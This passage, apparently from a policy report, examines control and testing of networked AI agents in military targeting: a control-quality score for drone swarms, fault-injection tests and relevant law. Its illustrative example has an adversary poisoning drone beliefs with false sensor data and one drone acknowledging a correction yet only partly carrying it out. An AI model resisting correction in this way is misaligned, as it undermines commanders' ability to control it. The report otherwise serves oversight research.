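| State divergence | The operator's understanding of the agent goes out of date | 1 minus the time since the last confirmed update, as a share of a maximum time | Below 0.5 |
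| Cascade severance | Agents react defensively to one another until people lose control of the group | Share of agents that respond correctly to a test command and behave consistently with their orders | Below 0.7 |

The irreversibility budget limits the combined irreversibility of an agent's actions, which rules that consider one action at a time don't do. Each action gets a score from 0, for reading a database, to 1, for transmitting a weapons release. When the agent's total reaches the limit its commander set, it has to stop and ask for authorisation. Control probes are small, harmless test commands that the agent can't tell apart from real ones.

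The *Control Quality Score* is the lowest of the six measures, and it determines how much freedom the agents have:

| Score | Level | What the agents may do |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.8 | Normal | Continue the mission under routine monitoring |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | Elevated | Continue, with more frequent updates and probes |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | Restricted | Take only reversible actions, with the budget frozen and an update required before any new series of actions |
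| 0.2 to 0.4 | Minimal | Protect themselves and hold position, with explicit authorisation for each action |
| Below 0.2 | Safe state | Follow a preset routine, such as returning to base |

A program outside the agents enforces these limits, so an agent can't argue its way around them. Sahoo divides the work of building, checking and running the framework among developers, buyers, commanders, national regulators and international bodies.

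### Eight drones over a river

Sahoo illustrates the score with eight surveillance drones watching a contested river crossing. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from real drones or an experiment.

| Measure | Start | 23 minutes | 28 minutes | 33 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretation | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Correction | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| Belief | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
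| Irreversibility budget | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Time since update | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Group coherence | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| **Control Quality Score** | **0.92** | **0.64** | **0.58** | **0.71** |

At 23 minutes, an adversary feeds in false sensor data that suggests a valuable target near the crossing. Three drones accept it, but the operator doesn't. The belief measure falls to 0.64, and the commander asks for more frequent updates and sends those drones a probe.

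At 28 minutes, the commander tells the drones to disregard the target. Two of the three comply. The third acknowledges the order but makes only 40% of the intended change. The score falls to 0.58, and all eight drones are limited to reversible actions.

At 33 minutes, the commander resets the assessments that the third drone based on the false data, and the drone rebuilds them from approved sources. Provenance records identify the compromised feed, so the other drones can avoid it too. The score rises to 0.71, then to 0.86 after a scheduled update at 45 minutes, and the drones return to normal operations.

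Taking the lowest measure has a clear advantage over averaging. The average at 23 minutes is about 0.87, which would have left the drones at the normal level despite the false target. But the lowest measure doesn't show when several things go wrong together. Sahoo writes that the score at 28 minutes captured the combined effect of the belief and correction problems, but it would have been 0.58 even if the correction measure had stayed at 0.90.

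### Where the score can mislead

Group coherence stays at 1.0 while three of the eight drones share a false belief. The formula allows this because drones can answer probes and follow their last orders while being wrong about the target. At 28 minutes the value is harder to defend, because one drone is no longer doing what the commander ordered. Counting that drone as inconsistent would lower the value to 0.875, still well above the alert level. This measure would raise an alert only if at least three of the eight drones failed.

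The belief measure detects the false target only because the operator disagrees with the drones. An operator looking at a map updated with the same false data would probably have agreed with them. The gap would then have been close to zero, and the score at 23 minutes would have been 0.85, which counts as normal. The measure therefore needs an operator whose judgement is based on a separate source, such as a patrol or another sensor. That independence could be hard to preserve in a headquarters where connected models maintain the common operating picture.

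The measure also doesn't show who is wrong. If the drones had found a real target and the operator had mistakenly dismissed it, the score would have fallen in the same way, and a reset could have erased correct information. Sahoo recognises that operators can be mistaken but gives them the final say by default, subject to hard-coded safety limits and higher-level checks for a compromised operator. That is a reasonable way to keep control, but it means the score measures agreement between people and machines rather than accuracy.

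The example also applies its formulas inconsistently. The correction measure uses a target of 1.0 at the start, so a result of 0.92 stays 0.92. At 28 minutes the target is 0.6, which turns a result of 0.4 into 0.67. With a target of 1.0, the overall score would have been 0.40, at the bottom of the restricted level.

The final recovery to 0.86 also needs an explanation. The irreversibility budget stood at 0.71 and does not refill on its own, so the score could have passed 0.71 only if the commander had added to the budget, which the framework permits but the example doesn't mention. Adding to the budget would raise the score without undoing anything the drones had done.

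One low measure is enough to restrict the whole group, so an adversary could use false data to lower the score and ground the drones without physically attacking them. Sahoo calls this *denial of governance* and suggests keeping the thresholds secret and varying them slightly. The score also adds to the operator's work, since someone has to state a confidence level for every key assessment and confirm every update.

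Sahoo acknowledges that the measures still need calibration against real behaviour. Until then, the boundaries between levels are guesses. If the restricted level had started at 0.55 instead of 0.6, the drones could have continued to take irreversible actions at 28 minutes, and there is no evidence yet about which boundary would be safer.

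## Testing the whole system before and after it is fielded

Armed forces normally test a system in stages. Engineers who have tested a radio on the bench don't test every channel again after fitting it to a truck. They check only what the truck adds, such as vibration, a different power supply and interference from the engine. This saves a great deal of testing, but it works only if the radio behaves in the truck much as it did on the bench and the engineers know in advance how the radio and the truck affect each other.

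Connecting models weakens both conditions. In the port plan, the strike subagent receives whatever messages the supply and collection subagents generate that day, which may look nothing like the ones testers wrote for its bench test. The testers also can't list in advance how the agents will affect each other, because the agents write each message only during the run.

### The public record on testing

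Richard and colleagues studied how well existing test methods suit such systems. They screened 26 documents, extracted 240 testing practices from them and interviewed about a dozen specialists. They then identified the assumptions behind the methods and found eight that hold less well for agents. The examples on the right apply these to the port planner.

| Group | What testers assume | How the port planner can break it |
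|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | They can sort behaviour into classes and sample each one | Two orders to move a unit look alike, but one leaves the launchers unprotected |
| | They know the inputs when they design the test | The supply subagent chooses which database to search |
| | The set of connected systems is fixed | Someone adds a river-crossing subagent |
| Stability | Repeated trials sample the same stable process | The same order produces different plans |
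| | Evidence stays valid until somebody declares a change | The memory fills up while the software stays the same |
| | The objective stays the same | The planner starts to put the bridge ahead of the missile battery |
| Composability | Tests of the parts predict the whole | Three valid plans use different dates |
| Supervisability | A person can stop unacceptable behaviour | Plans arrive faster than an officer can read them |

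The assumptions matter because test results alone don't justify fielding a system. An *assurance case* consists of claims about the system, the evidence for them, and the argument that connects the two. A claim might be that a false supply figure reaches the commander in fewer than 5% of plans, and the evidence might be 100 test runs. The argument must then include reasons to believe that those runs resemble a war in which the memory is full, the enemy is sending false data and someone has recently added an agent. Richard and colleagues consider the argument the weakest part of an assurance case.

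They propose replacing broad claims, such as "the planner is safe", with ten narrower ones: three about specifiability, three about stability and four about combined systems. None is about supervisability, because evidence for that would have to come from experiments with people, which their review didn't cover. Their study therefore can't show whether armed forces have good ways to test human supervision.

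The study has other limits. Its documents are public and come mainly from the United States, Britain and NATO, so classified programmes may already have solved some of these problems. The researchers chose their interviewees through personal contacts. They also inferred the weaknesses from descriptions of methods and agents, without testing a fielded system.

### Four claims about combined systems

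The claim about *composition* is that testers have measured how far the combined system's behavior differs from what tests of its parts predicted, and can trace the difference to particular design choices. To support this claim, they would run the same scenarios while varying those choices. Four choices with three options each give 81 combinations, but nine well-chosen combinations cover every pair of options. Nine runs could miss a failure that occurs only when three particular options are combined, and nobody has shown that such failures are rare among agents.

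Testers would also attack the combined system. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker obtained unsafe output 43% of the time by combining two models, although each model alone complied less than 3% of the time.

Testing the parts separately can still help if the tests measure how each part responds to errors. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, measured how each agent's output changed when its input contained an error. They combined these measurements along the chain to predict how much the final output would change. The predictions ranked the test conditions well, with an average correlation of 0.84, where 1 is a perfect ranking. A method that ignored the steps in between averaged 0.47. But the predicted amounts of change were off by 0.22 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, hardly better than the simpler method's 0.25 to 0.26. The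 study tested question answering with a known arrangement of agents, so a planner that recruits new subagents would be harder to predict.

The claim about *interfaces* is that testers can observe the exchanges between agents and know how the system responds to changes in them. The proposed test is *fuzzing*, which means sending many slightly altered messages and recording what happens. A tester might remove "subject to national approval" from an ally's message, or change litres to gallons. The commander's order is also a message that a model must interpret, so testers should alter its wording too. However, testers cannot try every possible wording, so a system that passes many of these tests may still fail on a wording they did not try.

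The claim about *attribution and propagation* is that testers can trace a failure to its origin and describe how errors spread. They would use *fault injection*, deliberately inserting a known error and following it. The 14 failure modes that Cemri and colleagues identified could serve as a checklist. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a tool that delays, drops or shortens messages between agents and marks each fault in the log. Fault injection covers only the faults that testers think to insert.

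The *emergence* claim is that testers can detect abilities or goals that appear only when agents work together. Some of these are useful, since flexible teamwork is one reason to use several agents. One proposal tracks 12 measures of the agents' consistency, tool use, coordination and behavioural limits. Nobody has validated its thresholds, and a threshold that adjusts to recent behaviour can miss a slow decline. This claim seems the least developed of the four, because a change in the measures doesn't show whether the new behaviour is harmful.

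### Variation between runs

Suppose the port planner produces a workable plan in 80 of 100 runs, and in 77 of 100 after someone adds a subagent. The subagent may have made the planner worse, or the difference may be chance. Testers can't tell which until they know how much the results vary when the system hasn't changed.

*CausalOdyssey* (2026) tests AI agents that rank possible rare diseases for a patient. The researchers removed agents that run after the ranking and so can't affect it, then repeated the test on 624 patients. The share of patients whose correct diagnosis came first still moved by 1 to 2.5 percentage points, a change that could be mistaken for an effect of removing those agents.

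Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times on each of 500 tasks. Each setup's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and setting the models to their least random output didn't remove the variation. With a typical spread of 1.5 points, a tester needs about nine runs of each version to reliably detect a two-point difference, and about 36 to detect a one-point difference.

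*MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) found smaller spreads of 0.7 and 1.2 points for two models, not enough to change their ranking. Variation therefore matters most when testers are looking for a small difference.

Averages can also hide how unreliable a system is on a single task. One of Bjarnason and colleagues' agents solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. It solved 52.9% of them at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% all five times. A headquarters that saw one successful demonstration would not know which tasks the agent could do every time.

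### One false fuel figure

The following test uses invented numbers. Moving all the launchers across the river takes 60,000 litres of fuel, but the depot near the port holds only 40,000, so a workable plan has to move fewer launchers or wait for a delivery. The tester intercepts the supply subagent's message to the orchestrator and changes 40,000 to 90,000.

The tester runs the planner 100 times with the true figure and 100 times with the false one, restoring the same software, tools and memory before every run. An ordinary program adds up the fuel each plan needs before the delivery and compares the total with 40,000 litres. The program can identify a plan that relies on the false figure even if the plan never mentions it.

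| What happened to the plan | True figure | False figure |
|---|---|---|
| An automatic check stopped it | 3 | 38 |
| A staff officer rejected it | 2 | 17 |
| It reached the commander and needed too much fuel | 4 | 36 |
| It reached the commander and was workable | 91 | 9 |

The false figure got into 91 of the 100 plans, if every plan that the check and the officers stopped in the right-hand column relied on it. The automatic check caught 38 of them. Officers then saw the other 53 and caught 17, about a third, which left 36. Four plans needed too much fuel even with the true figure, so the inserted error added about 32 bad plans per hundred.

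With 100 runs, the true share of bad plans reaching the commander could plausibly lie between 27% and 46%. If the tester had stopped after ten runs with four bad plans, the range would have been about 17% to 69%. Yu and colleagues chose 100 measurements per agent because the spread in their estimates was by then about a fifth of what it had been at five measurements, and another 50 narrowed it only slightly. Testers can also use more scenarios with fewer repeats. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026) used 218 tasks, with 8 to 13 normal runs and 15 to 25 faulty runs for each.

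The human part of the test is harder to repeat. The officers would have to review 159 plans, and anyone who saw the same port twice would remember the fuel figure. If the tester wrote ten different scenarios, sixteen officers could share the plans, with no more than ten each. A third of the plans would contain the false figure, far more than a working system should produce. This would probably make the officers more alert than they would be in service, so the test would overstate how many errors they catch.

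The tester also has to introduce the fault at different points in the system. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, an error in the information that all the agents shared cut accuracy by 16 to 27 points on average, while the same error at one agent cut it by about 2 to 4. If the tester altered only the supply subagent's message, the planner could look robust to bad fuel data and still fail when the logistics database was wrong.

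Tests should include separate runs in which information is missing. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, damaged messages between agents in more than 15,000 runs on civilian tasks. Among the failures with full records, 20.7% gave no immediate warning. That share was 76.2% when part of a message was missing and 26.3% when its meaning had changed. Some of these runs gave the right answer and counted as failures only because the required evidence had disappeared, which is a strict standard but a sensible one for a strike plan.

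In another 318 runs, the work ended before the damaged message was due. Zhou and colleagues excluded these, since counting them as successes would have made the system look more robust than it was.

### Approval that expires

A good test result is weaker evidence about the planner a month later, when its memory has grown and its data sources have changed. Richard and colleagues therefore hold that commanders must keep renewing their approval to field a system. That approval would end on a set date, or earlier if the system's behaviour moved outside the range testers had measured.

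It would also end when someone added a model or an agent. Testing the new agent alone isn't enough, because agents that are safe separately can be unsafe together. If the port planner gained a river-crossing subagent, testers would have to repeat the fuel test on the whole planner.

Repeating every test after every small change would be wasteful. Richard and colleagues point to the US regulator of medical devices, which lets manufacturers agree with it in advance on a limited range of changes. A similar agreement for the port planner might allow new map data without a full retest, but not a new language model.

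Testers can look for undeclared changes by keeping a frozen copy of the approved system, periodically giving it and the fielded system the same inputs, and comparing the results. They also need to know how much the frozen copy's results vary between runs on the same inputs. If two runs of the frozen copy recommend different plans in 12% of cases, and the fielded system's plans differ from the frozen copy's in 30%, the fielded system has probably changed.

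The change may be an improvement. The fielded planner might avoid a bridge because it has stored a report, never sent to the frozen copy, that the bridge has collapsed. Testers can use the comparison to find cases where the planner's behavior changed, but someone still has to examine them.

### Different suppliers

If the planner and the model that checks it come from one supplier, both may miss the same error. Richard and colleagues suggest buying from several suppliers to reduce this risk. But models from different companies can also make the same mistakes, so testers should measure how often they do before relying on one to check the other.

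Suppose the planner and the checker each get 5% of cases wrong. If their errors were independent, the checker would be right in 95% of the cases the planner got wrong. But if tests show that both are wrong in 3% of all cases, the checker is wrong in three of every five cases the planner gets wrong, and right in only 40% of those cases.

Adding suppliers also increases the number of combinations to test. According to Kane and Chaudhry, on 1 May 2026 the Pentagon increased the number of companies whose leading models it allows on its most secret networks from one to eight. If any of the eight could fill each of a planner's four roles, there would be 4,096 possible combinations of suppliers. Kane and Chaudhry write that the Pentagon hasn't expanded its evaluation staff, facilities or legal capacity to match.

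### Official guidance and the people to carry it out

In April 2024, the Pentagon's AI office published guidance on testing AI during integration. Richard and colleagues cite it for the point that a combined system can behave in ways nobody can trace to one part. In January 2026, the British Ministry of Defence published a paper on test and evaluation. They adopt its broad definition of testing as gathering evidence to understand and improve a system as well as to show that it is safe.

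Both ideas suit connected agents, but there is less public information on how to apply them. Richard and colleagues found that retesting normally follows a declared software release. They found no established way to set a new baseline for a system whose behaviour has changed while its software hasn't.

The United States has also reduced its independent oversight of testing. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts to the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which Congress created in 1983 to oversee realistic trials of major weapons. He left it with 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, about half its previous size, and said a review had found redundant functions. The cuts didn't halve the amount of testing, because the armed services run most trials themselves, but they left fewer people outside the services to question the results. Toh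 and Ayoub (2026) write in a Brennan Center for Justice report, *The Business of Military AI*, that the Pentagon has "sharply curtailed" department-wide efforts to test major weapons and assess the risks to civilians.

Policy in 2026 added pressure on those who remained. Kane and Chaudhry report that the January AI strategy created a board that can waive testing rules that Congress hasn't written into law. The strategy also required the Pentagon to adopt leading models within 30 days of their release. A presidential memorandum of 5 June made assurance one of its four pillars, but didn't name an office to do the work or direct any money to it. The rigorous testing promised for Agent Network therefore depends on people and budgets that the public can't identify.

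Testers also need access to the systems they test. Toh and Ayoub question whether the Pentagon can get the data it needs from companies' proprietary systems. A tester who can't read or alter the messages between agents can't run the fuel test.

### The cost in time

The main objection is that such testing slows fielding while an enemy adapts. Hegseth has called the acquisition of new weapons technology "unacceptably slow", and Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, says the West has lost its ability to deter China because of excessive regulation and bureaucracy. During the war with Iran, Maven's developers added data sources in under 24 hours, and a month of tests would have left staff without information they needed.

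Kane and Chaudhry reply that soldiers learn to distrust a model whose failures nobody has identified, and work around it. Fielding a model quickly gains little if soldiers avoid using it. Toh and Ayoub give an example from Ukraine, where drones from American start-ups proved error-prone, hard to repair and easy to jam.

The automated part of a test can also be quick. Testing a false fuel figure and a missing one separately at each of three handoffs, with 100 runs per case and 100 normal runs, takes 700 runs. At ten minutes a run, 20 copies of the planner running in parallel would finish in about six hours. Writing the scenarios and finding officers to review the plans would take much longer, but testers could prepare the scenarios before a crisis and reuse many of them.

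The objection is therefore much stronger against a full retest after every change than against a prepared test that runs overnight. In an emergency, a commander could give analysts a new data source immediately but withhold it from the strike subagent until the overnight tests finish.

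## What laws, policies and contracts require

Keeping a new data source from a strike subagent until testing is finished is good practice, but probably no specific rule requires a commander to do it. Most laws and policies on military AI cover the weapon or the decision to fire it. A few cover the information behind that decision, usually indirectly.

| Instrument | Status | Does it reach information passed between models? |
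|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol I, Article 57 | Binding on its parties | Indirectly, through the duty to verify targets |
| Additional Protocol I, Article 36 | Binding on its parties | Only if the software counts as a weapon, means or method of warfare |
| Directive 3000.09 (2023 text) | Binding inside the Pentagon | Only where the models are part of a weapon system |
| US AI strategy, January 2026 | Binding inside the Pentagon | It promotes such exchanges but sets no rule for reviewing them |
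| House committee text for the 2027 defence act | Not law by mid-November 2026 | Probably, since it covers planning and targeting software |
| Senate committee text for the same act | Not law by mid-November 2026 | Partly, through records of how a system selected its targets |
| British and NATO principles | Policy | Partly, through traceability |
| US-Chinese nuclear statement, 2024 | Political | No |

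### The duty to verify a target

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, contains the most detailed rules on how to conduct an attack. Britain and China are parties. The United States and Iran signed it but never ratified it, and Israel did neither. The US military still accepts a duty to take feasible precautions to protect civilians. Article 57 of the protocol requires everyone who plans an attack, as well as the person who decides on it, to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. Someone must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military.

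In the grain store case, the officer's screen showed "two sources", and the database entry behind them was marked "last checked 2018". Checking that entry was feasible if she could have opened it in a minute and had an hour to decide, but this is much less clear if 300 other targets were waiting. When Britain ratified the treaty, it declared that commanders have to decide on the information from all sources reasonably available to them at the time. It would be hard to argue that a record she could open with one click was not reasonably available.

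But what is feasible also depends on how the headquarters built its system. If the orchestrator discards the dates, the officer can't check them, and the headquarters could claim that nobody could have known. This is a poor excuse, because Article 57 also requires constant care to spare civilians throughout military operations, and the people who chose a system without dates created the obstacle. Courts have yet to settle how far back in time this reasoning applies.

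Article 36 applies earlier, when a state develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare. The state must determine whether international law would prohibit using it in some or all circumstances. The treaty doesn't settle whether software that nominates targets needs this review, and states rarely publish their reviews. Klaudia Klonowska, a legal scholar, has argued that states should review AI decision-support systems under Article 36 even though they aren't weapons. The case for this is good when the software's output largely determines what a force attacks.

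Even if a state reviewed the port planner, the review would cover the system only as it was at that time. Under a Pentagon memorandum on counter-drone weapons, the armed services will not repeat a safety review of the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. Legal reviews should generally take no more than ten days once the reviewers have the information they need. The rule on repeat safety reviews is sensible for a jammer that stays the same for years. If officials applied it to connected agents, they would first have to decide whether a new subagent or a fuller memory was a material change.

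### Where Directive 3000.09 stops

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written about the 2012 version, points out that the directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop, although people often say it requires one. It requires anyone who wants to develop an autonomous weapon to go through a demanding review by senior officials, unless the weapon is exempt, as cyber weapons are.

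Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if it can choose and attack targets by itself after it is switched on. If an operator selects the targets, the weapon is semi-autonomous, even if software finds and identifies possible targets, points them out to the operator and determines when to fire. Semi-autonomous weapons must also allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment", but they normally don't need the senior review.

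A drone that flies to an area and picks a truck to attack by itself would need the senior review. If instead a chain of agents produced a list of 40 trucks, an officer approved the whole list in four minutes, and ordinary missiles hit them, the attack wouldn't need the review, because the officer selected the targets and the agents were never part of a weapon. The officer may still know very little about why those 40 trucks are on the list.

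In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, Bondar and Mande argue that the directive should also cover the software that fuses sensor data, assigns targets and directs the weapons. They would define an autonomous weapon system as any agent, in a munition or in the software commanding it, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The directive would then cover an orchestrator that fires by itself, as Scout AI's did in its test, but not the agents that produce the list of 40 trucks, as long as an officer still approves the list. Elsewhere they suggest covering any military agent whose actions can lead to a kill, a much broader scope that might include an agent that schedules fuel deliveries.

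The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. In late July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul, They Need an Update* still described the revision as pending and criticized the interchangeable use of terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised". It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline, so the 2023 text is the safest guide to what the directive requires.

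NSPM-11 comes closer than the directive to addressing the exchange of information between models. It requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's "operation and outcomes" and take corrective action. Monitoring only the final option would cover the outcome but not the operation. However, the memorandum creates no right enforceable in court, and Small Wars Journal (2026) notes that it doesn't specify who would carry out the "rigorous oversight" it promises. In the same article, one critic argues that this ambiguity benefits the people deploying the systems.

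### The January strategy and the older tenets

The AI strategy of January 2026 promotes information sharing between systems. It lets the Pentagon's AI office direct the release of data to cleared users with a valid purpose, and anyone who refuses must explain why. NSPM-11 adds shared exchanges for data and models that agencies can reach from several secure networks. Either measure could give an agent the newer movement table that it would otherwise have missed, but neither requires a headquarters to record what the agent did with the table.

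Older Pentagon policy is more helpful. The ethical principles the Pentagon adopted in 2020 include traceability, which means that staff should understand how a system works and be able to audit its methods and data sources. A 2021 memo turned these principles into six tenets of responsible AI, which encourage practices such as real-time monitoring. The tenets could support handoff review, but they have little force. Alissa Czyz, who directed a review of them for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the congressional watchdog, said "it's not a department instruction".

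The GAO surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects and published the results in October 2026. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four of the ten officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's responsible AI tenets. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and ten officials are too few to represent more than 300 projects. The staffing shortage is harder to dismiss. The division that manages education on the tenets had authority to hire ten people but had three in February, with little prospect of more.

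The Pentagon has set a stricter rule for software development. Its instruction, which took effect on 8 September, treats code written by AI as unverified input. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that a person must review and approve any AI-generated change to a function that is critical to safety or security. Teams must also record which models, versions and significant datasets they used. The instruction therefore requires handoff review and a provenance record for code. A person must examine code that an agent writes for a fire-control program before it is added, but the instruction doesn't apply to intelligence that the same agent writes for a strike plan.

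The two tasks differ because a developer can usually wait a day for a review, and a mistake in code affects every later use of the program. But the comparison shows that it is possible to write a rule about intermediate AI output and that the Pentagon thinks its staff can follow one.

### What Congress has passed and what it is debating

The defence authorisation act for 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, deals mostly with where AI comes from and how secure it is. AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions* lists a ban on AI systems from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* describes a framework for protecting military AI against physical and cyber attack. These provisions can keep a compromised model out of the chain, but they don't stop an approved model from shortening "possible launcher" to "launcher" when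 it passes on a report.

The act also set up a steering committee on advanced AI. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the committee's work includes a strategy with safeguards to maintain "appropriate human decision-making". The strategy could lead to rules on handoffs, but it wouldn't impose any itself.

The House committee's version of the 2027 act, which differs from the Senate committee's, would have the Pentagon revise Directive 3000.09 or write new guidelines for AI intended to "support, recommend, or materially influence" operational decisions on the use of force. The uses it names include operational planning, target development and weaponeering (choosing a weapon for a target), according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. This text would clearly cover the port planner and the agents behind the list of trucks.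 Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called it a "big change" and noted that conventional planning involves many people with different expertise, who check one another's work.

The House text has a wide scope but lets the Pentagon decide what the rules require. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation complains in *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons* that the House draft failed to strengthen the requirements for human oversight of these weapons.

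*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reports that the Senate committee's text would require covered systems to let operators supervise and stop them, give controllers adequate monitoring data, and keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. The Pentagon would also have to record failures, unintended behaviour and near misses in one repository. A separate House proposal would create a programme to report, track and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities, according to the law firm Wiley's *New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD* (2026).

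The duty to keep records of "logic" could require a headquarters to save every message between the agents, every search result and the version of every model. Or it could require only a paragraph in which the orchestrator explains its choice, and that explanation may not give the real reason. Only the fuller record would let an investigator trace the grain store's label back to 2018. The same bill would have the Pentagon prepare to deploy agentic AI "at scale and speed", according to Breaking Defense's *SASC's $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones* (2026), so the number of messages to save could grow quickly.

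A bill published by the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026) counts intelligence support to lethal targeting, and decision support in time-sensitive operations, among "high-consequence" uses of AI. Senator Mark Kelly's bill, *S. 4682* (U.S. Senate, 2026), is narrower, and its official title concerns human judgment in the use of force by autonomous weapon systems.

None of this was law in mid-November. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reports that the House passed its bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July. The Senate failed to open debate on its own version that month and hadn't returned to it by 17 November. Committee staff were negotiating a compromise. If Congress doesn't enact one before 3 January 2027, both bills lapse and Congress has to start again under Democratic committee leaders. A compromise that combined the House's scope with the Senate's duties would most improve oversight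 of handoffs, because planning software would have to keep the records. If the Senate's duties applied only to autonomous weapons, little would change for a chain of agents that advises an officer.

### Britain, NATO and China

British rules cover more kinds of AI than Directive 3000.09 does. Britain's 2022 policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. JSP 936, a directive of November 2024, applies to AI throughout defence, including software that only gives advice, and makes senior officers accountable for its responsible use. It calls for evidence throughout a system's life, which should include what happens when someone connects it to another system. But it leaves much to those officers' judgement and has no simple rule that a person must examine a given share of handoffs. Britain will need to settle how people should check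 handoffs soon, because its 2025 defence review called for a "digital targeting web" by 2027 to connect sensors, decision-makers and weapons across the services.

NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021. One is explainability and traceability, under which people should be able to review an application's sources and procedures. A coalition orchestrator that followed this principle would have to keep the words "subject to national approval" or at least a link to the message that contained them. The principles don't bind allies as a treaty would, and each ally implements them in its own way. NATO bought its own version of Maven in 2025, so allied staffs now have a shared system on which they could test what traceability means in practice.

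China says that people must keep control of weapons that use AI. Its 2021 paper called on states to be prudent and responsible with military AI. A 2022 paper defined unacceptable autonomous weapons as those that are lethal, act without human intervention throughout the task, can't be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. Few weapons that a military would want fit that description, and planning software falls well outside it. China doesn't appear to have published internal rules comparable to Directive 3000.09, so outsiders can't tell what its officers must check.

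### Oversight by contract

Suppliers can try to set limits in their contracts. The AI company Anthropic wanted its agreement with the Pentagon to bar the use of its model Claude in fully autonomous weapons and for surveillance of Americans. Hegseth insisted that the company allow any use the Pentagon considered lawful. According to an Associated Press story carried by Newsmax, President Trump then tried to stop all federal agencies from using Claude, Hegseth sought to label the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation. The dispute was still in court in May.

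Anthropic argued that current models aren't reliable enough to fire weapons without a person. The Pentagon argued that the law already limits what it can do, and that a private company shouldn't have a veto over military operations. It also worried about losing a tool in the middle of a war. That worry is a reasonable argument against letting a supplier switch off a model, but not against limits that both sides accept before delivery. The Pentagon could answer that someone still has to interpret those limits during a war, and that it can't wait for the company's lawyers.

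Neither side was arguing about handoffs. Anthropic's limit on weapons would have allowed Claude to summarise intelligence, merge reports and suggest targets, as long as a person made the final decision. A contract with that limit would not have affected the list of 40 trucks.

The dispute influenced later policy. NSPM-11 requires agencies to ensure that no company can, without the government's knowledge and approval, disable or materially modify an AI system that forces depend on. An analysis from Fudan University, in Shanghai, cites the Council on Foreign Relations for the view that this clause is a response to Anthropic. The memorandum also directs agencies to end contracts with companies that show a pattern of conduct inconsistent with its policies. The law firm Crowell & Moring's advice to clients, *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*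 (2026), highlights this termination clause as a key point. A supplier that made review of handoffs a condition of sale would have to consider how the Pentagon might react. Offering provenance labels as a product feature would be safer.

At least one later agreement mentions human oversight. A person familiar with it told the Associated Press that a company supplying AI for classified networks had secured language requiring oversight of any mission in which its systems act autonomously or semi-autonomously. "Semi-autonomously" could cover agents that advise an officer as well as weapons that fire by themselves. The company is unnamed and the clause is unpublished. The clause adds nothing to current practice if "oversight" means that an officer approves each strike. If it means that someone can inspect and correct the agents' work during the mission, it would be the most useful rule on handoffs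 that any American supplier is known to have obtained.

OpenAI says it secured assurances similar to those Anthropic wanted. The passages it has published bar its system from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The limit therefore depends partly on Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon can rewrite.

### What a supplier can see on a classified network

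A supplier also needs to know whether its customer is following the contract. On an ordinary commercial service, a company can scan requests to its model and block some of them. A classified network is separate from the internet, and the government controls access to it. Anthropic told the court that it can't see what military users type into Claude on such networks, and can't alter or shut down the model there. The government and the cloud provider must approve any update.

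The company knows its own model best, including how it trained the model, how the model did in tests before delivery and which version it delivered. It can build refusals into the model or add a separate program that screens requests. After delivery, it depends on what the customer reports, or on employees with security clearances if the contract gives them access.

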